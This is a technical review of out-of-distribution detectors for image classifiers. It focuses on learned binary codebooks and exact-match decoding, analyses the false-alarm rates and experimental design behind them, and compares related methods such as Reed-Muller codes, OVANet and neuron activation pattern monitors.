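Nearest-code decoding comes from error-correcting output codes. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri (1995) adapted these from the codes that protect messages sent over noisy channels. They treat the correct class as the message and the learned bits as a copy that may contain errors. In one of their examples, six bits describe a handwritten digit, and the first bit records whether it contains a vertical line. If a new digit gets the code 110001,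 the nearest class code is 110000, so the digit is classified as a 4.

If every pair of class codes differs in at least $d_{\min}$ bits, nearest-code decoding corrects up to $\lfloor (d_{\min}-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits, because the correct code is still the closest. Dietterich and Bakiri give a 15-bit code for the ten digits with $d_{\min} = 7$, which corrects up to three. The six-bit code is not guaranteed to correct even one, because its codes for 4 and 5 differ in a single bit, and 0 and 8 have the same code in the printed table.

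When any two class codes differ in at least $d_{\min} = 7$ bits, a familiar input with one to six wrong bits can't match another class's code, so the exact-match rule flags it instead of mislabelling it. Nearest-code decoding guarantees the right label for up to three wrong bits, but with four it may choose the wrong class. The exact-match rule therefore avoids more wrong labels, but it raises a false alarm for every error that nearest-code decoding would have corrected.

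LLC's codes can't be very far apart. To guarantee the correction of three wrong bits, a codebook must reserve 1,351 strings for each class: its code and every string within three bits of it. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 1,351,000 strings, but there are only 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so no 20-bit codebook for ImageNet can guarantee more than two corrections. Giving similar classes similar codes may lower this limit further. In the toy codebook, cat and dog differ only in the third bit, so if the network gets that bit wrong for a cat, both rules accept the cat as a dog.

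Larger distances help only if the bits don't all fail together. *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) models each bit as an estimate with random noise and studies how much error this adds to that of the best possible classifier. It proves that a large distance between codes is necessary and sufficient to reduce the extra error, which falls exponentially with the distance when the noise in different bits is independent. If the bits share noise at the level of classes, no codebook can eliminate the extra error. When a cat looks like a dog, for example, several of the bits that separate the two classes may be wrong at once.

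LLC's wrong bits seem to be concentrated in fewer images than they would be if each bit failed independently. The 20-bit network gets an average of 19.2 bits right per image. With independent errors at the same rate, all 20 bits would be right for about 44% of images, but exact matching finds the correct class for 69%.

### A threshold that takes whole values

Between the two decoding methods lies a rule that accepts an input if its code is within $r$ bits of some class code. This amounts to an ordinary OOD score with a threshold:

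$$S(x) = \min_{\ell}\; d_H\big(B(u(x)),\,B(C_\ell)\big), \qquad \text{flag if } S(x) > r$$

where $d_H$ is the Hamming distance. The exact-match rule sets $r = 0$. In the toy codebook, $r = 0$ accepts three of the 16 strings, $r = 1$ accepts 13, and $r = 2$ accepts all of them, which is the same as nearest-code decoding with no detector.

So the codebook detector does have a threshold, $r$, but it has very few possible values. An operator can't adjust it to get a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, because the rate jumps each time $r$ changes by one. The exact-match rule, $r = 0$, is usable without data because zero is an obvious choice.

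The introduction to *LLC* describes flagging an input only if its code differs from every class code by more than one bit, but the method section and the experiments describe exact matching. A tolerance of one bit would accept both the blurred truck and the house number in the toy example.

An operator could also derive the tolerance from the codebook. Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Hash Encoding for On-the-Fly Fine-Grained Category Discovery*, do this in a system that discovers new categories, such as bird species, one image at a time. They train the class codes to be at least $d_{\max}$ bits apart, choosing $d_{\max}$ with the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a result about how many codes of a given length can keep a given distance. The system accepts an image as a known category if its code is within

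$$r = \max\big(\lfloor d_{\max}/2 \rfloor,\,1\big)$$

bits of that category's code. Otherwise it adds the image's code to the codebook as a new category.

With 12 bits and 200 categories, the formulas give $d_{\max} = 3$ and $r = 1$, so no string can be within the tolerance of two codes 3 bits apart. With 16 bits, they give $d_{\max} = 4$ and $r = 2$, so a string halfway between two codes 4 bits apart can match both. The usual error-correction limit, $\lfloor (d_{\max}-1)/2 \rfloor$, would keep $r$ at 1 and prevent this.

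Zheng and colleagues introduced the tolerance because a small change in a bird's pose can flip a bit in its code if the network's output for that bit is close to zero. This is more likely to happen in longer codes. An earlier system, SMILE, treats every distinct code as a category. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it found 924 categories with 16 bits and 2,910 with 64 bits, while the newer system found 318 and 493. The newer system also trains its codes differently, so the tolerance may not account for the whole improvement.

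Other codebook methods use a continuous score. Dietterich and Bakiri rejected uncertain inputs by applying a threshold to the difference between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest codes. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the outputs are from any consistent mixture of class codes, and also needs a threshold.

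### How much of the code space is unassigned

The case for treating unassigned codes as OOD begins with a count. If a codebook has $m$ distinct class codes of $k$ bits, a string chosen uniformly at random falls within $r$ bits of one of them with a probability of at most

$$\frac{m}{2^k}\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{k}{i}$$

The sum counts the strings within $r$ bits of one class code. The formula gives an upper limit because a string may be within $r$ bits of several codes, but it is exact for $r = 0$. The table compares a hypothetical codebook that has no more bits than it needs with four code lengths that Kusupati and colleagues tested.

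| Bits | Possible strings | Distinct class codes | Random string matches exactly | Random string is within one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (hypothetical) | 1,024 | 1,000 | 98% | up to 100% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 990 | 3.0% | at most 48% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,000 | 0.1% | at most 2.0% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 1,000 | 0.003% | at most 0.08% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | at most 0.003% |

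Each extra bit halves the chance that a random string exactly matches a codeword. With 20 bits, a random string would escape detection about once in 1,000 times. Also accepting strings that differ from a codeword by one bit multiplies the maximum chance of escape by 21, to about 2%, and accepting differences of up to two bits raises it to about 20%.

If OOD inputs got random codes, an operator could calculate the share that would be flagged without seeing any of them. For the 20-bit exact-match rule, that share would be 99.9%. Longer codes would make chance matches rarer, but they also give familiar inputs more bits to get wrong. The 30-bit network gets 28.5 bits right on average, so it makes about 1.5 errors per image, compared with 0.8 for the 20-bit network.

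### Why unfamiliar images don't get random codes

A code is uniformly random only if every bit behaves like an independent toss of a fair coin. LLC computes the bits from features that the network learned to recognise known classes, and an unfamiliar image may share many of those features. If some bits also tend to agree with one another, many codes will hardly ever occur. In the extreme case where 20 bits form ten identical pairs, the network could produce only 1,024 different codes.

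Unfamiliar images often activate the learned features more weakly. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that deep classifiers mainly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features whose activation exceeded 1. Images of the known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about six.

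A weaker response lowers the maximum logit but doesn't necessarily change the code. Suppose a clear dog gives $u = (3,\ 4,\ 2,\ -3)$, and a fox, which is not a known class, activates the same features half as strongly, giving $u = (1.5,\ 2,\ 1,\ -1.5)$. The dog logit drops from 12 to 6, so a detector based on the maximum logit could catch the fox. But the signs are the same, so the exact-match rule accepts it as a dog. Taking signs discards the overall strength of the outputs, much as softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Weak outputs still help the detector in one way, because smaller disturbances are enough to flip their signs and produce an unassigned code.

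Very unfamiliar inputs may also get similar codes. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant, which tends to be the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For LLC's second phase, the constant at each position would be the fraction of training images whose class has a 1 there, so each sign would match the majority of training images.

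With equal numbers of cats, dogs and trucks, the majority bits are 1100, which is the code for cat. Inputs that drifted all the way to this constant would be classified as cats. With a 20-bit codebook, the majority code may well be unassigned, and then the drift would help the detector. An operator can check whether the code is assigned from the codebook and the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift, including images altered to fool the network, and many of their tests used distorted or restyled images of known classes instead of new classes.

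Another problem is that a network trained only on X-rays doesn't need a bit, or even a feature, for whether an image is an X-ray. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that an idealised classifier trained on a single kind of image discards any information that doesn't help it tell the classes apart. Their example is a model that calls the purple cartoon character Barney a dinosaur because it ignores the colour. Real networks don't compress their inputs that completely, and Yang and colleagues say this failure is rare with varied collections such as ImageNet.

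Variety doesn't protect against new classes that closely resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it knows. A new species of sparrow can have nearly all the features of a known species, and if it gets the same 20 bits, the exact-match rule accepts it.

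Even a modest share of such lookalikes would cause more misses than accidental matches would. If 30% of OOD inputs closely resembled a known class, and 70% of those lookalikes received its exact code, the detector would miss 21% of all OOD inputs. Adding ten more bits would help little if the lookalikes matched on those bits too.

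## How well does the codebook detector work, and what does 'no tuning' hide?

We can learn only by experiment how many unfamiliar images, and how many familiar ones, receive unassigned codes. Kusupati and colleagues describe such an experiment in an appendix to *LLC*. Their main reported result is that the exact-match rule, which needs no OOD examples, performs about as well as a threshold tuned for F1 on roughly 3,000 of them.

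### The experiment

The ID data were all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The OOD images came from two collections: ImageNet-750, with about 69,000 images from 750 classes of the larger ImageNet archive that were not among the classifier's 1,000 training classes, and MIT Places, with about 18,000 photographs of scenes. The main test mixed 10,000 random images from one of these collections with the 50,000 ID images, so π was 1/6.

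Kusupati and colleagues compared three detectors:

- The exact-match rule, using a ResNet-50 trained to output 20-bit codes.
- A threshold on the top softmax probability of an ordinary ResNet-50, tuned to maximise F1 on a validation set of the 50,000 ID images and a varying number of OOD images.
- The mean-and-spread threshold described earlier, computed from the same probability on just 50 OOD images.

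In the main test, only the number of OOD images in the validation set changed. The exact-match rule did at least as well as both baselines, and the F1-tuned threshold needed at least 3,000 OOD validation images to come close. In another test, the validation and test sets always had the same number of OOD images, so the F1-tuned threshold suited the test mix. The exact-match rule performed about as well as that threshold. The F1 scores appear only in plots, so there are no exact figures to compare.

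Together, the two tests suggest that the codebook outperforms F1 tuning mostly because the ratios are mismatched. When the ratios match, the two methods perform about equally well.

### Where the figure of 3,000 comes from

Adding OOD images raised both the sample size and the OOD share, because the number of ID images stayed at 50,000. The share was 1% with 500 OOD images and 5.7% with 3,000, still a third of the share in the test set. A low OOD share in the validation set makes the F1 threshold too high for the test mix, however many validation images there are.

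We can isolate the effect of the ratio with the bell curves used earlier, because we can compute their thresholds without sampling noise. The table gives each threshold's F1 at the test mix of π = 1/6.

| How the threshold is set | Threshold | F1 at π = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 at the share of 50 OOD to 50,000 ID | 3.12 | 0.23 |
| Best F1 at the share of 500 OOD to 50,000 ID | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Best F1 at the share of 3,000 OOD to 50,000 ID | 1.90 | 0.64 |
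| Best F1 at the share of 10,000 OOD to 50,000 ID | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| One standard deviation below the mean OOD score | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Accept 95% of ID inputs | 1.64 | 0.68 |

In the first four rows, F1 rises from 0.23 to 0.68 only because the validation set's ratio approaches the test set's. This effect alone could make F1 tuning seem to need thousands of OOD images. The number would also depend on the test set. If the test set had contained 500 OOD images instead of 10,000, a validation set with 500 would already have had the right ratio.

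Weighting the OOD images to match the test share would remove this effect. Sampling noise would remain, but the threshold doesn't need to be very precise here. On the bell curves, any threshold between 1.0 and 1.9 gives an F1 of about 0.64 or more, and a few hundred weighted images would usually be enough to find one in that range. To measure the effect of sample size on its own, Kusupati and colleagues could have kept the ratio at five to one while shrinking both groups.

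The experiment lacked its most important baseline, the ID-quantile threshold in the last row of the table. Like the exact-match rule, this threshold needs no OOD images, and on the bell curves it comes within 0.01 of the best possible F1 at this mix. Real softmax scores might behave quite differently, but the experiment didn't test the threshold on them. A direct comparison would set the softmax threshold to flag the same fraction of ID images as the exact-match rule, then check which detector catches more OOD images.

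### Other problems with the comparison

The detectors also used different networks. The ordinary ResNet-50 behind the baselines classifies 77% of ImageNet images correctly, while the codebook network, which had extra training to output its codes, classifies 74.6% correctly. Any difference in F1 could come from the features the networks learned rather than the rule. In a separate experiment, Kusupati and colleagues froze the codebook network and trained an ordinary linear classifier on its features, reaching 75.5% accuracy. They could have made a cleaner comparison by running the softmax baseline on that classifier, which would have kept the features the same.

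The design favours the F1-tuned baseline in two ways. The baseline was tested on the same ID images used to tune it, although this can't have helped much, since a single threshold can hardly overfit 50,000 images. Its OOD tuning images also came from the same collection as the OOD test images, which is a bigger advantage. OD-test showed how much accuracy detectors can lose without it.

Some of the Places images aren't really unfamiliar. ImageNet and Places both have classes for barns, greenhouses and restaurants, but the experiment counted every Places image as OOD, so a detector that accepted a photograph of a barn would have been marked wrong. This affects all three detectors, though not necessarily equally.

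Finally, the plots have no error bars. Kusupati and colleagues explain that they didn't repeat the ImageNet experiments because each one took three days. A small gap between two curves could therefore easily be due to chance differences in training.

### How many familiar images does the rule flag?

A NeurIPS reviewer of *LLC* wondered how well the detector could work if only 69% of familiar images received the code of their own class. Kusupati and colleagues called the concern valid and replied that F1 measures performance on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

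F1 combines missed OOD images and false alarms into one score, so detectors that an operator would treat very differently can have the same F1. On the test mix, an F1 of 0.56 could mean that the detector caught every OOD image and flagged 31% of ID images, or that it caught only half of the OOD images and flagged 6% of ID images.

The false-alarm rate isn't reported, but the classification results put limits on it. With 20 bits, exact decoding, which requires every bit to match, is 68.82% accurate. Nearest-code decoding is 74.57% accurate. These two figures divide the ID images into three groups:

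| ID images | Share | What the exact-match rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Code equals the right class code | 68.82% | Accepts |
| Nearest-code decoding finds the right class, but some bits are wrong | 5.75% | Flags |
| Nearest-code decoding picks a wrong class | 25.43% | Accepts if the code equals a wrong class code, otherwise flags |

The rule must flag every image in the middle row, because if one had exactly matched another class's code, nearest-code decoding would have picked the wrong class. So the false-alarm rate is at least 5.75%. If no image in the last row matches a class code, the rule flags all of those too, and the rate is 31.18%.

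Every image in the last row is either a false alarm or mislabeled. At a false-alarm rate of 31.18%, every ID image the detector accepted would have the right label, but at 5.75%, about 27% of the accepted ID images would have the wrong one. A low false-alarm rate would therefore have a drawback, and many of the false alarms at the high end would be useful because they would prevent a wrong label.

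The true false-alarm rate is probably somewhat above the lower limit. When nearest-code decoding finds the right class, the code is an exact match 92.3% of the time. If the wrong answers matched a class code just as often, the false-alarm rate would be 7.7%. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the wrong answers probably contain more stray bits, which would raise the rate above 7.7%.

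### A fixed rule whose performance still depends on the ratio

In the same reply, Kusupati and colleagues described their method as unaffected by the ratio of ID to OOD images in the validation and test sets. That is true of the validation set, because the method doesn't use one. The ratio in the test set doesn't change the rule, but it does affect the rule's precision and F1.

We assume the detector catches every OOD image, which is the best case for detection. The table shows the results at the two limits of the false-alarm rate, with OOD as the positive class.

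| OOD share | Precision if 5.75% of ID flagged | Precision if 31.18% of ID flagged | F1 if 5.75% of ID flagged | F1 if 31.18% of ID flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 76% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1/6 | 78% | 39% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 1/100 | 15% | 3% | 0.26 | 0.06 |

At π = 1/100, even this perfect hit rate leaves at least 85% of the flags on familiar images, and any missed OOD images would raise that share. An ID-quantile threshold has the same weakness, but it lets the operator choose the false-alarm rate, whereas with exact matching the network determines it.

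### Code length is a setting too

The exact-match rule has no adjustable threshold, but someone still has to choose the code length in bits. The table shows results for the three lengths that gave every ImageNet class a distinct code. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the share of correctly decoded images that the rule still flags.

| Bits | Exact accuracy | Nearest-code accuracy | Limits on the false-alarm rate | Correctly decoded images flagged |
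|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.82% | 74.57% | 5.8% to 31.2% | 7.7% |
| 25 | 67.93% | 74.79% | 6.9% to 32.1% | 9.2% |
| 30 | 67.51% | 75.13% | 7.6% to 32.5% | 10.1% |

Longer codes improve nearest-code decoding but lower exact accuracy. They also make chance matches rarer, so lengthening the code tends to produce more hits and more false alarms, much as lowering the threshold on an OOD score does.

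With a variant of the method, an operator could adjust the detector's strictness after training by choosing how many bits it reads. Kusupati and colleagues trained a 30-bit codebook whose first 20 and first 25 bits also work as codebooks, with about the same accuracy as ones trained separately. Reading fewer bits can only remove flags, as raising a threshold does, because an input that matches a class code in all 30 bits also matches it in the first 20.

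The detection experiment used only 20-bit codes, so the best code length for detecting OOD images is unknown. The 20-bit codes had the highest exact accuracy of the lengths tested, measured on the same 50,000 images that later served as ID data. Choosing the length by exact accuracy requires no OOD images, but it is still a form of tuning, and it doesn't account for how many unfamiliar images the detector misses.

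The network matters even more than the code length. With the same 20-bit codebook, MobileNetV1, a smaller network, reached an exact accuracy of only 53.2%, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 46.8%. An operator also can't simply add a codebook to a finished classifier. When Kusupati and colleagues froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained only the final step that produces the bits, exact accuracy was about 21%. Retraining the last three layers as well brought it back to roughly 68%. The softmax baselines need no retraining. The codebook method avoids the need to collect OOD images, but learning the codebook alone took about two days.

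Kusupati and colleagues acknowledged some of this flexibility to another reviewer of *LLC*. They wrote that the strictness of the match could vary with the amount of noise in the training labels, which would allow a trade-off between ID and OOD performance. Once an operator adjusts the strictness, the detector has a threshold again.

### A later codebook detector with published error rates

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) tested a similar detector and published both error rates in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*. They took their class codes from a standard family of error-correcting codes instead of learning them, and trained a separate network for each bit. Each network decides whether the input belongs to a particular set of about half the classes. The system tolerates a chosen number of wrong bits.

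They designed their method mainly to resist images altered to fool a classifier, but they also ran an ordinary OOD test, with handwritten digits as the ID data and pictures of clothing and random noise as the OOD data. The table gives the results for 32-bit codes that differ from one another in at least 16 bits. The F1 scores are computed from the two error rates, with clothing as the OOD data.

| Wrong bits allowed | Digits flagged | Clothing missed | F1 at π = 1/2 | F1 at π = 1/6 | F1 at π = 1/100 |
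|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 14.7% | 1.0% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.6% | **0.96** | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 0.95 | **0.91** | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 46.6% | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.53** |

The tolerance with the best F1 rises from one bit to two and then to six as OOD inputs become rarer. Lipton and colleagues' condition predicts the same shift for an ordinary score threshold. Exact matching doesn't give the best F1 at any of the three shares. Allowing one wrong bit removes more than three-quarters of the false alarms and lets through only another 2.6% of the clothing.

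An operator could measure the false-alarm rate without any OOD data, because it depends only on the digits. Most operators who saw the rate fall from 14.7% to 3.4% with a tolerance of one bit would probably allow that tolerance. But they would then be tuning the detector on ID data, just as they would if they set a threshold at a quantile.

Code length had a larger effect here than in *LLC*. With 16-bit codes at least 8 bits apart, exact matching flagged 3.9% of digits and missed 6.0% of the clothing. With 32-bit codes, it flagged 14.7% and missed 1.0%. Allowing one wrong bit in the 32-bit codes flagged fewer digits and missed less clothing than exact matching with the 16-bit codes.

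These results also show that the codes for unfamiliar images are far from random. A random 16-bit string would match one of the ten digit codes 0.015% of the time. Noise images matched 0.61% of the time, about 40 times as often, and clothing images matched 6.0% of the time, about 400 times as often. With 32 bits, the chance of a random match is about two in a billion, yet almost one clothing image in 100 matched. Fentham and colleagues suggest that clothing shares simple visual features with digits, and that networks trained only to sort classes into two groups may rely on such features.

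Harder classification tasks produced far more false alarms. With 47 kinds of handwritten letters and digits, exact matching on a 32-bit code flagged 27.7% of familiar images. On CIFAR-10, with a 16-bit code, it flagged between 57% and 60%. The published percentages for CIFAR-10 add up to 103%, so at least one is wrong. The CIFAR-10 networks were small and classified only 77% of images correctly when decoding allowed up to three wrong bits, so a stronger network would presumably produce fewer false alarms.

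The letters can also be used to check the method used above to bound *LLC*'s false-alarm rate. Exact decoding was 70.0% accurate, and allowing up to seven wrong bits raised this to 89.2%. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate should be between 19.1% and 30.0%, and the measured rate was 27.7%, towards the upper end. *LLC*'s rate could still be near its lower limit, because its codes are much closer together and similar classes tend to have similar codes, so a misclassified image is more likely to match a wrong class code exactly.

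Results also vary between training runs. Fentham and colleagues give two sets of results for a 16-bit digit detector with the same code settings. Under exact matching, the detector missed 6.0% of the clothing in one set and 3.9% in the other. With three wrong bits allowed, it missed 66% and 52%. Differences this large would matter when comparing curves as close as those in *LLC*.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

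No one appears to have published an independent replication of *LLC*'s 2021 detection experiment. Some later detectors are also described as using a learned codebook, but their codebooks contain continuous quantities instead of strings of bits, so their scores need a threshold. In their work on welding, Hahn and colleagues measure the distance from an input's internal representation to the nearest codebook entry. A larger distance suggests an unfamiliar input.

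*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses a similar distance and evaluates it with the AUROC and another measure that covers all thresholds. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its correctly classified images lay closest to the codebook, followed by its misclassified images, then images from CIFAR-100, then images of house numbers. The exact-match rule discards this ordering because it treats a code with one wrong bit the same as a code with five.

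Work on detectors that need no OOD examples remains limited. In February 2026, Mondal and colleagues called tuning without OOD data an "often neglected problem".

The most important missing figure is the exact share of ImageNet validation images that receive an unassigned code, for which we have only a range of 5.75% to 31.18%. Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues have released the trained 20-bit network, its codebook and their classification code, although their instructions don't mention a script for the OOD test. Anyone with the 50,000 validation images could easily get the figure by running the network once and counting how many receive an unassigned code.

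## What other detectors come with a built-in cut-off?

The exact-match rule gets its cut-off from training rather than from a validation set with OOD examples. Other detectors do something similar, but each leaves at least one choice that affects how strict it is. The five below date from 2018 to 2021, and some have newer versions, including one from 2025. The last two still need a threshold but are included because one uses discrete codes, as a codebook does, and the other computes its score without any data.

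| Design | Flags an input when | Source of the cut-off | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no classifier for each class | The likeliest class's own classifier gives it less than 50% | Training images of similar classes | The weight of one training term |
| Stored activation patterns | Its pattern of active neurons is unlike any from training | Correctly classified training images | The allowed distance and the neurons to monitor |
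| A boundary around each class | It falls outside the boundary | Training examples of the class | How tightly the boundary fits |
| Improbable codes | Its improbable codes add up to a high score | Validation images with artificial anomalies | Two thresholds |
| Data-free scores | Its score is above a threshold | None built in | The threshold |

### A yes-or-no classifier for each class

*OVANet* (Saito and Saenko, 2021) is a method for adapting a network trained on labelled images from one source, such as Amazon product pictures, to unlabelled images from another, such as webcam photographs. Some of the new images show classes that the labelled set lacks. These count as OOD, and the network should reject them. Webcam images of known classes count as ID despite their different style. Some earlier methods tuned a threshold on labelled validation data. Another, ROS, rejected about half of the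 new images, and DANCE calculated its threshold from the number of known classes.

OVANet uses an ordinary classifier to pick the most likely class, then a separate yes-or-no classifier for that class to check whether the image belongs to it. The network rejects the image if the yes-or-no classifier gives it a probability below 50% of belonging to the class (Silva, Sebe and Almeida, 2023, *Tightening Classification Boundaries in Open Set Domain Adaptation through Unknown Exploitation*).

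This cut-off would mean little if the yes-or-no classifiers had learned only from easy examples. A cat classifier that only had to tell cats from trucks could accept foxes too. For each labelled image, OVANet therefore trains just two of them, the one for the correct class $y$ and the one for the wrong class that most readily accepts the image:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) + \max_{j \neq y}\big[-\log(1-p_j(x))\big]$$

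Here $p_j(x)$ is the probability from the classifier for class $j$. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 0.7 from the cat classifier, 0.6 from the dog classifier and 0.05 from the truck classifier. The loss is 0.36 from the cat classifier plus 0.92 from the dog classifier, with nothing from the truck classifier. With 200 known classes, averaging over all the wrong classes would give the dog classifier's error a weight of only 0.5%.

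The known classes thus stand in for unknown ones, which works better when some of the known classes are similar to each other. In tests without the unlabelled images, adding known classes improved the rejection of unknown ones or left it unchanged.

OVANet normally also trains on the unlabelled images, using a loss term that pushes each yes-or-no probability towards 0 or 1. The weight of this term is the only setting specific to the method. Saito and Saenko chose 0.1 from the results of one task with unknown classes and used it throughout. They found that performance was stable across other values. The unlabelled images were also the test images, so the network had already trained, without labels, on the OOD images it was supposed to reject.

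The table shows what each part of the training contributes when a network trained on photographs of 200 classes has to label paintings, some of which belong to 145 unknown classes. The last column is calculated from the other published figures.

| Wrong classes used for each image | Unlabelled images used | AUROC | Unknown images rejected | Known images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 66.1% | 11.3% | about 50% |
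| Hardest only | No | 67.2% | 57.8% | about 44% |
| Hardest only | Yes | 67.6% | 74.4% | about 40% |

Training on the hardest wrong class raises the hit rate from 11.3% to 74.4% but the AUROC by only 1.5 points. It moves the scores relative to the 50% cut-off but hardly improves the ranking of the images, so the detector also rejects more known images.

### Changing the number of unknown classes

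Saito and Saenko also kept 10 known classes and varied the number of unknown ones from 2 to 20. If every class had the same number of images, the OOD share would range from 17% to 67%. OVANet matched or beat the other methods throughout, while ROS did poorly when unknown images were rare.

The ROS result follows from arithmetic. At an OOD share of 17%, a method that rejects half of all images must reject at least 40% of the known ones. At 67%, it can reject at most 75% of the unknown ones.

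These results use the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on unknown ones. For a fixed detector, the H-score doesn't depend on the OOD share, so a stable H-score doesn't imply stable precision. Adding unknown classes also changes the kinds of OOD image as well as their share, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

A hand-set threshold can fail badly. In a test with 300 known bird species and 255 unknown ones, DANCE, which uses such a threshold, rejected only 4.6% of the unknown birds. OVANet rejected 63.1%, although the two methods were almost equally good at telling the known species apart.

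Silva and colleagues extended OVANet by pausing training halfway and collecting the unlabelled images that it rejected with a probability above 90%. They then trained the yes-or-no classifiers to reject these images more firmly. This raised the H-score by up to 4.7 points on one benchmark and 1.3 on another, but someone now has to choose the 90% cut-off.

### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, add a monitor to a trained classifier without changing it. They pick a layer near the output where each neuron outputs either a positive number or zero. Writing 1 for a positive output and 0 otherwise turns each input into a string of bits.

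The monitor stores the strings of all correctly classified training images, with a separate list for each class. When the network later labels an input as a dog, the monitor raises a warning if no string in the dog list is within a chosen Hamming distance of the input's string.

It stores each list as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same answers. A lookup needs at most one step per neuron, however many strings the diagram contains.

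The diagram also makes it easy to accept nearby strings. For the string 001, ignoring one bit at a time gives ?01, 0?1 and 00?, where ? can be 0 or 1. Together these cover 001, 101, 011 and 000, which are all the strings within one bit of 001. Repeating the step extends the distance to two bits. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for large layers the monitor tracks only the neurons that most affect the output for the class.

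Cheng and colleagues choose the distance by increasing it step by step on a labelled validation set until a warning is reasonably likely to coincide with a misclassification. They tested one monitor for handwritten digits and another for stop signs. The counts below come from their percentages, which are consistent with 10,000 digits and 240 traffic-sign images.

| Distance | Digits flagged | Flagged digits with a wrong label | Signs flagged | Flagged signs with a wrong label |
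|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | not tested | not tested | 11 | 6 |

For the signs, a distance of 3 removes 68 of the 79 flags and misses only two more wrong labels. However, the reported 54.54% of warnings that coincide with a wrong label is just six out of 11. For the digits, the larger distance misses many more wrong labels. The classifier mislabels 119 digits, and the monitor catches 82 of them at a distance of 0 but only 19 at a distance of 2.

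All of these are familiar kinds of image, so the test doesn't show how many OOD inputs the monitor would catch. The classifier's mistakes stand in for OOD inputs, as in DeVries and Taylor's recipe. However, the fraction of warnings that coincide with a wrong label is a form of precision, so it depends on the classifier's error rate. Improving the classifier would lower this fraction at every distance, and the operator might then choose a larger distance even though OOD inputs were no easier to detect.

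### Observed patterns and assigned codes

The monitor stores the patterns that the training images produced, so an operator can add one to a finished classifier without retraining the classifier. A single class can have thousands of these patterns, whereas a learned codebook assigns each class one code.

The drawback is that a familiar image can easily produce a pattern that no training image did. At a distance of 0, the monitor never flags a correctly classified training image, but it flagged 7.7% of new digits and 33% of new signs. More training data would add some of the missing patterns to the list. With a codebook, more data can't add codes, but it can help the network output the right ones.

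Most possible patterns stay unassigned in both designs. The digit monitor uses 40 neurons, which allow about 1.1 trillion patterns. Even if all 60,000 training digits had different patterns, less than 0.005% of possible patterns would be within two bits of a training pattern. But as with a codebook, this share is a poor guide to the hit rate, because unfamiliar images don't produce random patterns.

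### Guaranteeing silence near the training data

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tried such monitors on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in lighting caused false alarms. Allowing a larger Hamming distance would have suppressed some of them, but Hamming distance counts all bit flips equally, even though a neuron's bit flips much more easily when its output is near zero.

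Cheng's alternative widens the list only where a small disturbance could flip a bit. For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. Allow every input value, or every value in some earlier layer, to change by up to $\Delta$.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the resulting value of each monitored neuron.
3. Record 1 if both bounds are above the neuron's cut-off and 0 if neither is. Otherwise, allow both values.

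If the cut-off is zero and four neurons have the bounds 0.4 to 1.0, −0.2 to 0.3, −0.1 to 0.5 and −0.9 to −0.3, the monitor records 1??0. This stands for four patterns, because each of the two middle bits can be 0 or 1. The diagram stores them compactly by skipping those two bits.

Cheng proves that an input within $\Delta$ of a training example, measured at the chosen layer, never triggers a warning. The proof doesn't rule out missed warnings, since an unfamiliar input may also produce a stored pattern. The bounds can also be wider than necessary, and the monitor then accepts patterns that no disturbance of up to $\Delta$ would cause.

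On the race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten pictures a second, that would be a drop from about four false alarms a minute to less than one. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as well as before, but gives no hit rates. Some other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning. The operator still has to choose $\Delta$, which determines how strict the monitor is, much as a threshold would.

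Cheng also describes a version with two bits per neuron, which record whether the neuron's value is very low, low, high or very high. In their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the four levels have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring levels 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are two levels apart, differ in only one.

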